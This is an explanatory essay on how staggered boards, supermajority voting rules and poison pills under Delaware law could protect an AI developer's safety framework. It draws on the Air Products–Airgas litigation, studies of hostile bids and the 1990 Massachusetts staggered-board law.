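# Staggered Boards, Supermajority Votes and the Protection of AI Safety Commitments

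## How directors are replaced and charters are amended

A staggered board, also called a classified board, is a board of directors split into classes, usually three, with shareholders electing one class each year. A supermajority rule requires a decision to win more than a simple majority, often two-thirds of all outstanding shares. American companies have used both mainly to resist takeovers. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) found staggered boards at 58% of a large sample of US public companies in 1998.

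Staggered boards and supermajority votes slow change at the top of a company, so they might also help protect an AI developer's safety commitments. A developer may publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and later come under owners or directors who want to abandon it. How much protection the two devices give depends on what those people would have to change and how long that would take.

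How well a safety commitment is protected depends largely on where the company wrote it down. This section describes Delaware's rules because Delaware law governs a large share of American public companies, as well as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

### Charter, bylaws and board policy

The charter, which Delaware calls the certificate of incorporation, is the hardest of a company's documents to change. Section 242 of the state's corporation statute, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, requires the board to adopt a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. Holders of a majority of the outstanding stock must then vote in favour, though a few minor changes, such as a new company name, need no shareholder vote. Shareholders therefore cannot start the process, and even someone who buys 90% of the shares cannot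 amend the charter without the board's support. Because the vote requires a majority of outstanding shares rather than of votes cast, an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against.

Bylaws are the company's internal rules, and they cannot contradict the charter. Section 109, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation*, lets shareholders amend them without the board. Directors can amend them only if the charter allows it, and shareholders keep their power even then. The default threshold is also lower, since section 216, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, requires only a majority of the shares present at the meeting. If a safety commitment appeared only in the bylaws, that majority could remove it at a single meeting, even if the directors objected.

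A board policy depends only on a decision by the board or management. Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, puts the company's business under the board's direction. Under the default rule in section 141(b), a majority of the seats is a quorum, and a majority of the directors present can act. On a board of nine, five directors can hold a meeting and three of them can pass a resolution without a shareholder vote or a filing with the state.

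Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a policy of this kind. When the company introduced it in 2023, changes required the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Shareholders had no vote on changes. Anthropic describes its approach as iterative and has revised the policy often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July. A policy about a technology that changes this fast would soon be out of date without frequent revision, but a board that wanted to weaken the policy could revise it just as easily.

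### The staggered board in Delaware law

A staggered board protects the directors who decide on a policy's text by making them slow to replace, but it does not directly protect the text.

Section 141(d) allows a company to divide its directors into as many as three classes. If there are three, the first class's initial term ends at the next annual meeting, the second's a year later, and the third's two years later. After that, each class is elected for a full three-year term. A company can set up the classes in its charter, in an initial bylaw or in a bylaw that its shareholders adopt.

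Staggered terms would achieve little if shareholders could freely remove directors before their terms ended. On an ordinary board, section 141(k) lets the holders of a majority of the shares remove any director, or the entire board, with or without cause. If the board is staggered, shareholders can remove directors only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. Section 141(k) does not define cause, but the word usually means misconduct or unfitness. It would be hard to argue that a director gave cause for removal merely by voting for a safety policy that investors disliked.

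A company that elects all its directors every year generally cannot give them this protection. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, struck down provisions in the energy company Vaalco's charter and bylaws that allowed directors to be removed only for cause, according to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's note *In re Vaalco Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2016). The court held that such provisions are valid only if the board is staggered or the company has cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder put all its votes behind one candidate.

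Even with removal only for cause as the default, many staggered boards are easy to get around. Bebchuk and colleagues call a staggered board "effective" only if it meets three conditions. The charter must establish the classes, because shareholders could abolish classes set only in the bylaws by amending them. Directors must be removable only for cause. Shareholders must also be unable to pack the board by creating extra seats and filling them with their own candidates.

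The condition about packing is the easiest for companies to overlook. Suppose nine directors all oppose a challenger, the bylaws fix the number of seats (the usual arrangement under section 141(b)), and the bylaws let shareholders fill new ones. A majority of shareholders could then enlarge the board to 19 and elect ten allies of the challenger at once, giving the challenger control even though the original nine kept their staggered terms. A challenger who had already won three seats at an annual meeting would need only four more, for seven seats out of 13.

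A company can block this by fixing the size of the board in the charter. It can also adopt a bylaw that lets only the directors set the size, but then it must make that bylaw hard to amend. Circon, a medical device maker that US Surgical tried to buy in 1996, had such a bylaw, and amending it required the votes of two-thirds of the outstanding shares. Insiders held about a quarter of the stock, so US Surgical would have needed roughly 89% of the remaining shares, and it did not try. Circon's staggered board was effective only because the supermajority rule protected the bylaw.

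### Why the poison pill forces a buyer to win elections

Before the mid-1980s, lawyers considered the staggered board a rather weak takeover defence. A buyer could offer shareholders a good price, acquire a majority of the stock and wait. The directors would know they would lose their seats within two annual meetings, and most observers expected them to resign early rather than serve out their terms under a hostile majority owner.

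A poison pill, formally a rights plan, effectively stops a bidder from taking control by buying shares without the board's consent. It gives shareholders the right to buy new stock at a large discount if anyone acquires more than a set stake without that consent. The threshold was typically 10 or 15% when Bebchuk and colleagues wrote. The buyer who crosses it cannot buy at the discount, so the other shareholders' purchases reduce both the buyer's voting power and the value of its holding. The expected loss is so large that, for more than fifteen years after the pill was introduced, no bidder deliberately triggered one and carried on buying. A board can adopt a pill after a bid arrives, as Circon's directors did immediately after US Surgical's offer.

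The board can cancel a poison pill it has adopted, and getting it cancelled is the buyer's only practical route. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the pill in 1985, and the state's courts later came close to letting directors keep one in place indefinitely, partly on the ground that shareholders who wanted the offer could elect directors who would cancel the pill. In the late 1990s the same courts struck down versions that limited newly elected directors' power to cancel it. A buyer must therefore win a majority of the board before it can buy the shares, whereas before the pill it could buy the shares first and then take control of the board.

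If shareholders can replace the whole board at once, a poison pill holds off a buyer only until they vote. Without a pill, staggered terms only delay a majority owner from taking control of the board. When a company has both, a buyer must win two elections a year apart while owning only a small stake.

Having to win a second election exposes a bidder to financial risk as well as delay. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that shareholders will seldom vote for a bidder's candidates without a firm offer price, so a bidder facing a staggered board must hold its price open for a year. In their example, a company worth $100 a share is equally likely to be worth $130 or $70 in a year, and in either case the bidder could get 20% more value out of it than its current managers. The bidder offers $110. If the shares rise to $130, shareholders reject the offer. If the shares fall to $70, shareholders accept,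 and the bidder pays $110 for something worth $84 to it. The offer in effect gives shareholders free insurance against a fall in the share price. Consistent with this reasoning, Bebchuk and colleagues found that no hostile bidder between 1996 and 2000 gained control of an effective staggered board by winning elections.

A staggered board and a poison pill are less of an obstacle to an investor who already holds stock and campaigns for new directors without trying to buy the company. Such an investor doesn't need to cross the pill's trigger or keep a purchase offer open, and only has to wait for the elections. If the pressure to drop a safety commitment came from existing shareholders rather than an acquirer, the combination would be much weaker than its reputation in takeovers suggests.

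### How long it takes to win a board of nine

On a board of nine directors in three classes of three, a challenger whose candidates win every contest needs two annual meetings to gain a majority. A majority is five seats, and the challenger wins three at each meeting.

If meetings are twelve months apart and the challenger appears *m* months before the next one, it takes control of an annually elected board after *m* months and of the staggered board after *m* + 12 months. The wait for the staggered board is therefore a little over one year if the challenger appears just before a meeting, and about two years if it appears just after one.

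Nomination deadlines increase both figures. Company bylaws commonly require shareholders to name candidates well before the meeting, and a challenger who misses the deadline has to wait until the following year. Each company sets its own deadline, so the three months assumed in the table is only an illustration. The table's averages also assume that challengers are equally likely to appear at any point in the year.

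| Board | Shortest wait (months) | Longest wait (months) | Average (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected annually | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Effective staggered board, three classes | 12 | 24 | 18 |
| Elected annually, nominations close 3 months ahead | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| Effective staggered board, nominations close 3 months ahead | 15 | 27 | 21 |

The deadline shifts every figure by three months, so the difference between the two boards stays at twelve months. That difference is due to staggering and doesn't depend on when the challenger appears.

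In practice, the intervals between annual meetings vary somewhat. Under section 211, shareholders can ask the Court of Chancery to order a meeting if the company has not held one within 30 days after its scheduled date or, if it set no date, within 13 months after its last meeting. A reluctant board can therefore stretch two intervals to about 26 months before a court intervenes. *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017) observes that most acquirers will not keep a hostile bid open for even one 13-month interval. Bebchuk and colleagues found that bids cluster a little in the two or three months before annual meetings, so actual waits are probably somewhat shorter than the averages.

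The minimum wait for control matters more than the average. If all directors stood for election together once every three years, which Delaware does not allow, the average wait would be 18 months, the same as for the staggered board. Yet a challenger with good timing could win every seat within a week. With an effective staggered board, a challenger must wait at least a year for control, regardless of timing.

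Section 228 lets shareholders act by written consent without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it, if the holders of enough outstanding shares sign consents and deliver them within 60 days of the first. When directors are elected annually and shareholders can remove them without cause, a challenger can use consents to replace the whole board within weeks. IBM began collecting consents against the software company Lotus in June 1995, and Lotus agreed to a sale less than a week after the offer became public. The six-month average in the table therefore applies to a company that has barred written consent and denied shareholders the right to call special meetings. Consents do not help a challenger replace an effective staggered board sooner, because shareholders cannot remove its directors early by any method.

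### Supermajority rules for shareholders and for directors

Section 102(b)(4) allows a charter to require, for any corporate action, the votes of a larger portion of the stock or a larger number of directors than the law would otherwise demand. Under Section 242(b)(4), only that same greater vote can alter or repeal the requirement. Otherwise, a simple majority could repeal a two-thirds requirement and then repeal the clause it protected.

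The board and a simple majority of the outstanding stock can normally put a two-thirds rule into the charter, but only two-thirds can take it out. Shareholders can therefore bind later shareholders more tightly than they were bound themselves. The rule requires two-thirds of the shares outstanding, which is a much higher bar than two-thirds of the votes cast. This is how proposals at Tesla could win most of the votes and still fail.

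These provisions are current. Delaware amended its corporate law effective 1 August 2026, but Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes to only three sections, and the change to section 242 concerns votes on the number of shares a company may issue.

This protection has gaps. Section 242(b)(4) covers supermajority rules in the charter but not those in the bylaws. Some rules are invalid if they appear only in the bylaws. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Frechter v. Zier* (2017) describes how the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that required two-thirds of the voting stock to remove a director. A company may also leave Delaware. A Court of Chancery opinion by Vice Chancellor Fioravanti concerns a company whose charter required two-thirds of the voting power to amend or repeal its provisions. The board proposed to convert the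 company into a Nevada corporation, which by statute requires only a majority of the outstanding shares, and the chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes. A supermajority rule that mentions amendments but not conversions or mergers leaves room for dispute over whether it covers them.

For votes by directors, Section 141(b) lets either the charter or the bylaws require more than a majority. If a company required two-thirds of all nine directors to change its safety framework, six would have to agree, where the default might need only three, and any four could block the change. A challenger facing a staggered board would reach six seats at the second annual meeting, so the rule would add nothing to the wait. A three-quarters requirement would raise the number to seven, which would take a third annual meeting and extend the wait to between two and three years.

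Unlike a staggered board, a rule requiring a supermajority of directors to change a safety framework binds the directors already in office. But if the rule covers every change, it makes tightening the safeguards after a bad discovery as hard as loosening them. A company could limit the rule to changes that weaken the framework, but someone would have to decide which changes do so, and that is often unclear in a long technical document. Shareholders can repeal a bylaw without the board, so a director supermajority meant to withstand them has to go in the charter.

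### Changing directors, changing the charter, changing a policy

A company can slow a change of directors without slowing a change of policy, so the two delays need to be considered separately.

A challenger who sets out to win the nine-seat board the day after an annual meeting cannot repeal the safety framework for about two years. Once its six directors take their seats, they can repeal the framework the same day if it is a board policy with no special voting rule. If the commitment is in the charter, they must propose an amendment, give shareholders at least ten days' notice of a meeting (or gather written consents, where the charter permits them) and win a majority of the outstanding stock. If the charter requires two-thirds, they may lose that vote year after year. A supermajority rule has no time limit, so it works more like a veto held by whoever owns the remaining third, including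 shareholders who never vote.

Even if nobody challenges the board, the directors in office may change their minds. They can drop the policy at their next meeting, or without a meeting if all of them consent. They can also hand the board to other people, because section 141(b) allows a director to resign at any time and section 223 usually allows the remaining directors to fill the empty seats. Each new director serves until that class next comes up for election. Staggered terms delay none of this, and the directors would need the shareholders' agreement only to amend the charter.

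## Air Products' bid for Airgas: how long a staggered board delayed a buyer

Air Products spent sixteen months trying to buy Airgas, another industrial gas company based in Pennsylvania. Airgas had nine directors in three classes and a poison pill with a 15% trigger, so Air Products needed to win two annual elections to complete the purchase over the incumbent directors' opposition. It won the first election but dropped its bid before the second.

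### Six offers, all rejected

The bid began at a private meeting on 15 October 2009, according to the trial judge, Chancellor Chandler (2011), in *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc*. John McGlade, the chief executive of Air Products, met Peter McCausland, who had founded Airgas and still ran it, and offered to buy Airgas for $60 a share in Air Products stock. The Airgas board said no in November and again in December, then rejected $62 a share in January.

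Airgas's shares had dropped to $27 in March 2009, during the financial crisis, and had recovered only to the mid-$40s. Its directors thought Air Products was trying to buy the company before the economic recovery reached their business. They were largely right about the motive, since McGlade wrote to Air Products' board in January 2010 that "the pricing window is favorable". Chandler saw nothing improper in a buyer wanting a low price.

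On 4 February 2010 Air Products announced its bid publicly. A week later it launched a tender offer, an offer made directly to shareholders to buy their stock at a stated price. The offer depended on the Airgas board cancelling the pill, so Air Products nominated three candidates for election to that board at the next annual meeting. It also kept raising its price.

| Date of offer | Price per share | Form |
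|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2009 | $60 | Air Products stock, proposed privately |
| 17 December 2009 | $62 | Up to half in cash, the rest in stock, proposed privately |
| 11 February 2010 | $60 | Cash, offered to all shareholders |
| 8 July 2010 | $63.50 | Cash |
| 6 September 2010 | $65.50 | Cash |
| 9 December 2010 | $70 | Cash, described as "best and final" |

Airgas's board also gained time by delaying the annual meeting. The bylaws had required a meeting by August, but in April the board gave itself the power to choose the date. It picked 15 September, partly so that it could show shareholders another quarter of results.

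At that meeting shareholders elected all three of Air Products' candidates, and McCausland lost his seat. Eight days later the directors created a tenth seat and appointed him to it, though another director took over as chairman. Air Products could still have gained a majority the following year, because three more wins would have given it six of the ten seats.

### The bylaw that would have saved eight months

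Air Products had also asked shareholders to approve a bylaw moving the annual meeting to January, beginning in 2011. The second election would then have followed the first by four months. The bylaw passed with 51.8% of the votes cast, or 45.8% of the shares entitled to vote.

Airgas sued over the bylaw. Its charter said that each class of directors would serve until the annual meeting "held in the third year following the year of their election". The directors next up for election had won their seats in 2008, and January 2011 was in the third year after that, so on a literal reading the bylaw was consistent with the charter. The Court of Chancery found the charter's wording unclear, resolved the doubt in favour of shareholders' voting rights and upheld the bylaw on 8 October 2010.

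The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision on 23 November. Justice Ridgely (2010), in *Airgas, Inc. v. Air Products and Chemicals, Inc*, agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought that the way companies used it settled its meaning. Of 89 Delaware companies in the Fortune 500 with staggered boards, 58 had similar wording in their charters, and 46 of those told their shareholders that directors served three-year terms. Air Products itself used the wording and described it that way. The court concluded that Airgas's directors had terms of about three years, and that 28 months was too short to count as a full term.

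The court also relied on Airgas's supermajority rules. The charter required 67% of the voting power to remove a director without cause or to adopt any bylaw inconsistent with the company's existing bylaws on directors. The court held that cutting eight months from directors' terms amounted in substance to removing them early, and that 45.8% was far short of the necessary vote. Without those rules, the staggered board would have been much weaker, because a bare majority of the shares voted could have brought the second election forward.

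The court said that four months was not approximately a year, but it did not say exactly how far apart annual meetings must be. Airgas expected to hold its next one in August or early September 2011. Air Products' earliest chance of a majority would then have come about 18 months after it made its bid public and nearly two years after McGlade's first visit. The 18-month wait happens to match the average calculated earlier for a nine-seat board.

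Air Products lost a quicker route to a board majority by winning the bylaw vote. Before the September meeting, Airgas had promised that if the January bylaw failed, it would hold a special meeting on 21 June 2011 at which shareholders could elect a majority of the board. The bylaw passed, so the promise lapsed, and the Supreme Court then struck the bylaw down.

### Why the Court of Chancery left the pill in place

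Air Products and a group of Airgas shareholders had meanwhile asked the Court of Chancery to order the board to cancel the pill. Delaware judges review a takeover defence in two steps. The directors must show first that they reasonably saw a threat to the company, and then that their response was proportionate. A response fails the second step if it makes winning control of the board "realistically unattainable".

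Chandler ruled for Airgas on 15 February 2011, with evident reluctance. He thought the pill had served its purpose, because shareholders had heard the board's case for a year, had seen four quarters of improving results and knew all they needed to about the $70 offer. But he considered himself bound by Delaware Supreme Court decisions that treated an inadequate price as a threat in itself, even when the bidder offered cash for every share.

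The threat, on this reasoning, was that shareholders would accept too little. By December 2010 arbitrageurs and similar short-term investors held about 46% of Airgas. Arbitrageurs buy shares after a bid to profit from the gap between the market price and the bid, and experts for both sides expected most of them to take $70 whatever the company might later be worth. A long bid can therefore change who the shareholders are, giving some of the deciding votes to people who bought their shares because of the bid.

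Chandler then considered whether Air Products still had a realistic way to win. One possibility was a special meeting, since Airgas's charter, unusually, let holders of 67% of the shares remove the whole board without cause. Airgas therefore did not quite have an "effective" staggered board as Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian define it, but the difference was small in practice. Airgas's directors and officers held 11% of the stock, and holders of another 12% had not voted in September. Without those shares, Air Products, which owned 2%, would have needed the votes of about 87% of the remaining shares. Neither side's voting expert could name a challenger who had ever won by such a margin.

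The other route was to wait for the next annual meeting, where Air Products would need only a majority of the votes cast for each seat. Chandler thought Air Products could very realistically win there. The Supreme Court had held a few months earlier, in a case about the software company Selectica, that a staggered board combined with a pill delays a bidder but does not shut it out. Chandler wrote that if Air Products would not wait eight more months, that was a business decision by its own board.

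Air Products' finance chief testified that the company's shares had fallen by roughly 10 to 15% when it announced the bid, and that its shareholders had carried that loss for almost a year. The legal test was whether a patient bidder could win, but Chandler acknowledged that he knew of no bidder that had stayed for two years and won two elections to remove a pill.

### How the new directors came round

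Air Products had told Airgas's shareholders that its three board candidates, John Clancey, Robert Lumpkins and Ted Miller, were independent and would consider the offer without bias. They did, and by December all three opposed it.

Clancey, who had run large shipping companies, knew little about Airgas's position when he arrived except that it had rejected the bid. At his orientation on 1 November, he challenged the economic assumptions in the company's five-year plan and questioned executives about a new company-wide software system. The 2009 version of the plan had included the system's costs but not its benefits. Clancey told the court he came away "very impressed".

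The board, including its new members, then told Air Products that Airgas was worth at least $78 a share in a sale. Representatives of the two companies met for an hour and a half on 4 November but made no progress. On 7 December the three new directors wrote to the chairman, complaining that he had overstated their agreement. They said they had accepted $78 as a figure that might start a conversation and had never called it the minimum. They also asked for their own lawyers and financial adviser. Clancey later compared the letter to a poker bet, made to push the other directors into hiring an adviser who had not yet taken part in the fight.

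The bet succeeded within days. The board hired Credit Suisse, a bank all three were happy with, and its analysts "easily concluded" that $70 was too low. The directors unanimously rejected the offer on 21 December, at a meeting where Clancey said, "We have to protect the pill."

It is debatable how much weight the new directors' change of mind deserves. Chandler gave it a great deal, and he found Clancey a credible witness, though he had less confidence in Miller. But the five-year plan came from Airgas's management, and the new directors first examined it among colleagues who had been defending it for a year. Chandler also wrote that he did not share the board's confidence in its strategic analysis. The December letter is the best evidence that the new directors judged the matter for themselves, since directors who were simply deferring to their colleagues would hardly have challenged their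 chairman in writing while the case was still in court.

If Airgas had elected its whole board at once, Air Products could have replaced every director in a day, and its nominees could have cancelled the poison pill before reading the company's plan. Because the board was staggered, they had to work alongside the incumbents, with full access to the company's information but too few votes to act on their first impressions.

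An AI developer with a staggered board might get the same benefit. Suppose investors elected three directors who thought the company's safety framework cost too much. Those directors would have a year to read internal test results and question the people who ran the tests before a second election could give them a majority. That would help only if they were open to persuasion. Chandler pointed out that Air Products could have nominated people committed to cancelling the pill, such as three academics known for criticizing staggered boards. Directors elected on a promise to repeal a safety framework might just wait out the year. They could also persuade enough incumbents to weaken the framework long before the second election.

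Air Products withdrew its offer after the ruling. In November 2015 the French company Air Liquide agreed to buy Airgas for $143 a share in cash, slightly more than twice Air Products' last price of $70, and it completed the purchase the following May. US share prices rose by roughly half between the ruling and that agreement, so shareholders who kept their stock did better than if they had taken the $70 and invested it in the wider market. The board's claim that $70 was too low looks sound in hindsight, but this is one company's experience, during years when the economy recovered much as the directors had hoped.

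### Hostile bids from 1996 to 2000

To see how often resistance turned out well for shareholders, Bebchuk and colleagues collected data on hostile bids for American companies from 1996 to 2000. They compared outcomes for targets with and without an effective staggered board, over shorter and longer periods, and ran further tests to allow for other differences between the companies. They found that no bidder had won control of an effective staggered board through board elections. This still held a decade later, when Airgas's voting expert testified that he knew of no case in which a bidder had replaced a majority of a staggered board at two consecutive annual meetings.

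The defence also affected bids that never reached a second vote, because a bidder who can't credibly threaten to replace the board has less bargaining power. Their estimates for an average target were as follows.

| Outcome of the bid | Effective staggered board | Other boards |
|---|---|---|
| Target stayed independent | 61% | 34% |
| First bidder bought the target | 14% | 34% |
| Another buyer bought the target | 25% | 32% |

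The staggered board was a strong defense but well short of a veto, since 39% of the protected targets were still acquired after their directors agreed to a sale or found a buyer they preferred.

Bebchuk and colleagues found that shareholders of companies that stayed independent ended up worse off on average than if they had accepted the bid. Any increase in the price paid for targets that did sell was too small to make up for this loss. Overall, they estimated that effective staggered boards reduced shareholders' returns by 8 to 10% at companies facing hostile bids. Airgas would count as an exception on that measure, because its shareholders gained from staying independent.

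Delay didn't usually lead to persuasion either. Circon, the medical device maker that US Surgical pursued for 26 months, also had two dissident directors on its board. One of them, Charles Elson, said of sitting among hostile colleagues, "We were surrounded." A director who favoured resistance said he had advised the chief executive to wait, believing that something would turn up, and US Surgical did eventually lose interest. Circon's chief executive admitted that the delay had hurt the company. It couldn't keep its sales force together despite generous incentives, and its sales stayed flat throughout.

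These cases suggest that the extra time helps most when the two sides disagree about facts that a new director can check. Airgas's directors had a forecast to defend and could show newcomers the company's financial records. At Circon, the two sides remained opponents after both had seats on the board.

The study covers only companies that received hostile bids, during a short period that included a stock market boom. A staggered board may discourage some bidders from appearing at all, and those who do appear may be unusually determined or may have picked unusually weak targets. These limits affect the cost estimate of 8 to 10% much more than the finding that no bidder won at the ballot box.

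Mark Gordon, a partner at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, the law firm that later helped defend Airgas, replied that takeover defences could work and still be good for shareholders. A board that is hard to remove can, for instance, hold out for a higher price in a negotiated sale, and such sales greatly outnumber hostile bids. The three professors answered with additional data and reported no significant gain in the prices paid in negotiated deals. That weakens the bargaining argument but provides little evidence about other possible benefits, such as letting managers commit to long projects.

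Bebchuk and colleagues also proposed a compromise. A board could use the pill to block a bid until it lost one election fought over that bid, and after that the courts should make it stop. Martin Lipton, who invented the pill, thought the problem largely theoretical because boards almost never kept resisting after losing a vote, but Airgas's board did. Chandler declined to decide whether the professors' rule should apply, noting that Airgas did not have a strictly effective staggered board and that the newly elected directors had sided with the incumbents. A court might view the matter differently if the new directors still wanted to cancel the pill and the old ones outvoted them.

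### What investors thought the delay was worth

The two rulings on the January bylaw created an unusual chance to measure how investors valued staggered boards. Companies with staggered boards had long tended to be worth less than others, but that might be because weaker companies were more likely to keep them. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2011) recognised in *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders* that the Airgas litigation offered a way round this problem. The October ruling suddenly weakened staggered boards by letting shareholders shorten the gap between elections, and the November ruling restored their strength six and a half weeks later, while the companies themselves had hardly changed.

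If investors thought staggered boards reduced value, shares in the affected companies should have risen relative to others after the first ruling and fallen after the second. Cohen and Wang (2013), in *How do staggered boards affect shareholder value?*, reported price movements consistent with that pattern. Two opposite rulings make a more convincing test than one, because unrelated news that favoured these companies in October would be unlikely to reverse on the day of the November ruling.

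The result may depend on a few very small companies. Amihud and Stoyanov (2017), in *Do staggered boards harm shareholders?*, found that the result lost statistical significance once they excluded a handful of penny stocks, companies worth less than $10 million or shares that did not trade on an exchange. They also found no significant effect in an alternative sample. Cohen and Wang (2017), in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*, replied that their findings remained significant under many tests designed to address these objections.

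The effect is hard to treat as settled because leaving out a few tiny stocks can make it disappear, although the exchange does not show that the effect is zero. The October ruling left staggered boards in place and threatened only to shorten the wait between two elections, by eight months in Airgas's case. Even taken at face value, the price changes reflect only what investors expected to gain or lose from that shorter wait, mainly through takeovers. Judging how staggered boards affect a company over many years requires evidence from companies that had to adopt one.

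### Getting results with a minority of seats

An activist, an investor who buys a modest stake and campaigns to change how the company is run, does not need to get a poison pill cancelled and often needs far less than a majority of the board. Both voting experts in the Airgas case agreed that investors are more willing to elect a few dissidents than to hand over control, and an activist needs only the first election to seat them.

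Air Products' three nominees show what a minority of directors can do without a second election. Within three months of the vote, Airgas had a new chairman, had named a price, had met the bidder and, at the new directors' insistence, had hired another adviser. The three turned out not to want to cancel the poison pill, which they could not have done against the other directors' wishes.

Air Products later faced a challenge to its own board. In January 2025 its shareholders elected three candidates nominated by the investment firm Mantle Ridge to the nine-member board and voted out the chief executive, Seifi Ghasemi. Within weeks the company appointed Mantle Ridge's candidate for chief executive, Eduardo Menezes, and announced that it would abandon three large American projects. Mantle Ridge had won a third of the seats, the most a challenger could win in one year on a nine-seat staggered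 board. But all nine Air Products directors stood for election every year, so the remaining directors knew that shareholders could replace them a year later.

A staggered board removes that immediate threat for most of its members. The oil refiner Phillips 66 had one in May 2025, when the activist fund Elliott contested the four seats up for election and won two. Elliott wanted the company to sell or spin off its pipeline business, but two directors could only argue for that, not order it. The other directors had one or two years left to serve, so they could disagree without risking their seats that year.

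Many activist campaigns never reach a vote, because the company settles by offering the activist a board seat or two. A staggered board lets directors refuse to settle, but they may still do so to avoid an expensive public fight, even when most of them are in no danger of losing their seats that year. If investors were pressing an AI developer to relax its safety framework, and that framework were a board policy, the directors could agree to add a new director and revise the framework in the same settlement, without an election.

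## The 1990 Massachusetts law: what imposed staggered boards did to companies

In April 1990 Massachusetts imposed staggered boards on the public companies incorporated there, whether or not their shareholders wanted them. The legislature was trying to stop one takeover, but the law also let researchers study how companies fared over the next several years with staggered boards they had not chosen.

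### BTR's bid for Norton

Norton, based in Worcester, made sandpaper, industrial abrasives and ceramics. It employed 16,000 people, 3,000 of them in Massachusetts, according to *Takeovers* (1990), a scornful article in Reason magazine. In March 1990 the British conglomerate BTR offered $75 a share in cash, 50% above the price a month earlier (Daines, Li and Wang, *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?*, 2021). Norton had a poison pill, but its shareholders elected the whole board every year. BTR nominated its own candidates for the coming annual meeting, and if they won that one vote, they could cancel the pill.

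Norton's managers warned employees and politicians that BTR might lay off workers and cut research and charitable giving. Employees burned the Union Jack at demonstrations. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that more than 120 members of Congress asked President Bush for a national-security investigation of the bid. BTR's chief executive, John Cahill, said Norton's board wanted to "entrench itself and its management", according to The Herald, a Scottish newspaper.

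Norton's managers and their allies, with help from Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, proposed a bill to stagger the boards of all companies incorporated in the state. Both houses passed it on 17 April, in an emergency session that only a handful of representatives attended, and Governor Michael Dukakis signed it the next day. The law meant BTR had to win two elections to control Norton's board. Less than two weeks after the signing, Norton's managers agreed to sell the company to Saint-Gobain, a French group, for more than BTR had offered.

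Norton's defenders had campaigned against foreign ownership, but a foreign buyer acquired the company anyway. The law gave the directors time and bargaining power, which helped them get a better price. It didn't restrict whom they could sell to, so Norton's workers had to rely on whatever the directors chose to bargain for.

The law made a staggered board the default, but a company's directors could opt out and opt back in at any time, even after a hostile bid arrived. Shareholders could not vote to opt out for two years, and after that they needed a supermajority. Daines and colleagues found no company whose shareholders had opted out. The directors of EMC, a Massachusetts technology company, did opt out, though they could still reverse that decision. According to Tech Monitor, EMC's chairman, Richard Egan, complained that the legislature was offering business the same privileges that the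 state's incumbent politicians enjoyed.

### What happened to 57 companies that had no choice

Most research on staggered boards compares companies that chose one with companies that didn't. This comparison can mislead because weak companies may be more likely to have staggered boards in the first place, a problem the Airgas studies tried to avoid. It can also hide a real harm if shareholders approve staggered boards mainly at companies whose managers they already trust.

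The Massachusetts law largely removed this problem. Apart from Norton, companies came under it because they had incorporated in Massachusetts, typically years earlier, not because of how they were performing in 1990. If they then did better or worse than similar companies elsewhere, the law is a plausible reason.

Daines and colleagues identified 57 Massachusetts companies that had no staggered board before the law. They matched each one with two companies in the same industry that also lacked a staggered board and were incorporated in other states, excluding Delaware. The 114 control companies were as close as possible to the Massachusetts companies in assets, age and the ratio of book value to market value.

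Their main measure was Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets in its accounts. Investors value a company with a Q of 1.6 at 60% more than its accounts do. The calculation is called a difference in differences:

effect of the law = (change in Q at the Massachusetts companies) − (change in Q at the control companies)

The "before" period ran from 1984 to 1990 and the "after" period from 1991 to 1997. Subtracting the change at the control companies from the change at the Massachusetts companies removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a rising stock market. Both groups started with an average Q of about 1.6. After the law, Q rose by 14.3% at the Massachusetts companies relative to the controls.

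Companies that were young or research-heavy account for the whole gain, and the estimate for the remaining companies was close to zero. Daines and colleagues called a company "innovating" if it was younger than the median or if its research spending, relative to sales, was in the top fifth of listed companies. Since either trait was enough, it is unclear from this result whether youth or research mattered more.

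| Change relative to control companies | All 57 companies | Innovating companies | Innovating companies that analysts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobin's Q | +14.3% | +17.7% | +25.3% |
| Capital and research spending | +9.4% | +13.2% | +18.8% |
| Patents | +10.1% | +13.0% | +23.1% |
| Patents, weighted by later citations | +33.2% | +35.9% | +50.7% |
| Return on assets, in percentage points | +1.6 | +2.1 | +3.4 |

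Daines and colleagues think managers who no longer feared quick removal felt freer to spend on projects outsiders could not yet judge. The last column fits that explanation, because managers followed by Wall Street analysts had the most reason to worry about short-term results. Institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds also increased their holdings, which had averaged 26% of the shares, by about 4 percentage points relative to the controls.

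The gain to shareholders looks more modest when expressed as a return. Someone who bought the Massachusetts companies in May 1990 had earned 320% by the end of 1997, compared with 281% for the control companies, a difference of about one and a half percentage points a year.

### How much one state's law can prove

All 57 companies were incorporated in one state, so anything else that favoured Massachusetts companies in the 1990s could be mistaken for an effect of the law. About half of the 57 were in information technology, which boomed in the same years. Daines and colleagues ended their main test in 1997 to avoid the peak of the dot-com bubble. They also tried matching the Massachusetts companies only with Californian ones, which were as well placed to benefit from the boom. This barely changed the estimate, which came to 14.9%.

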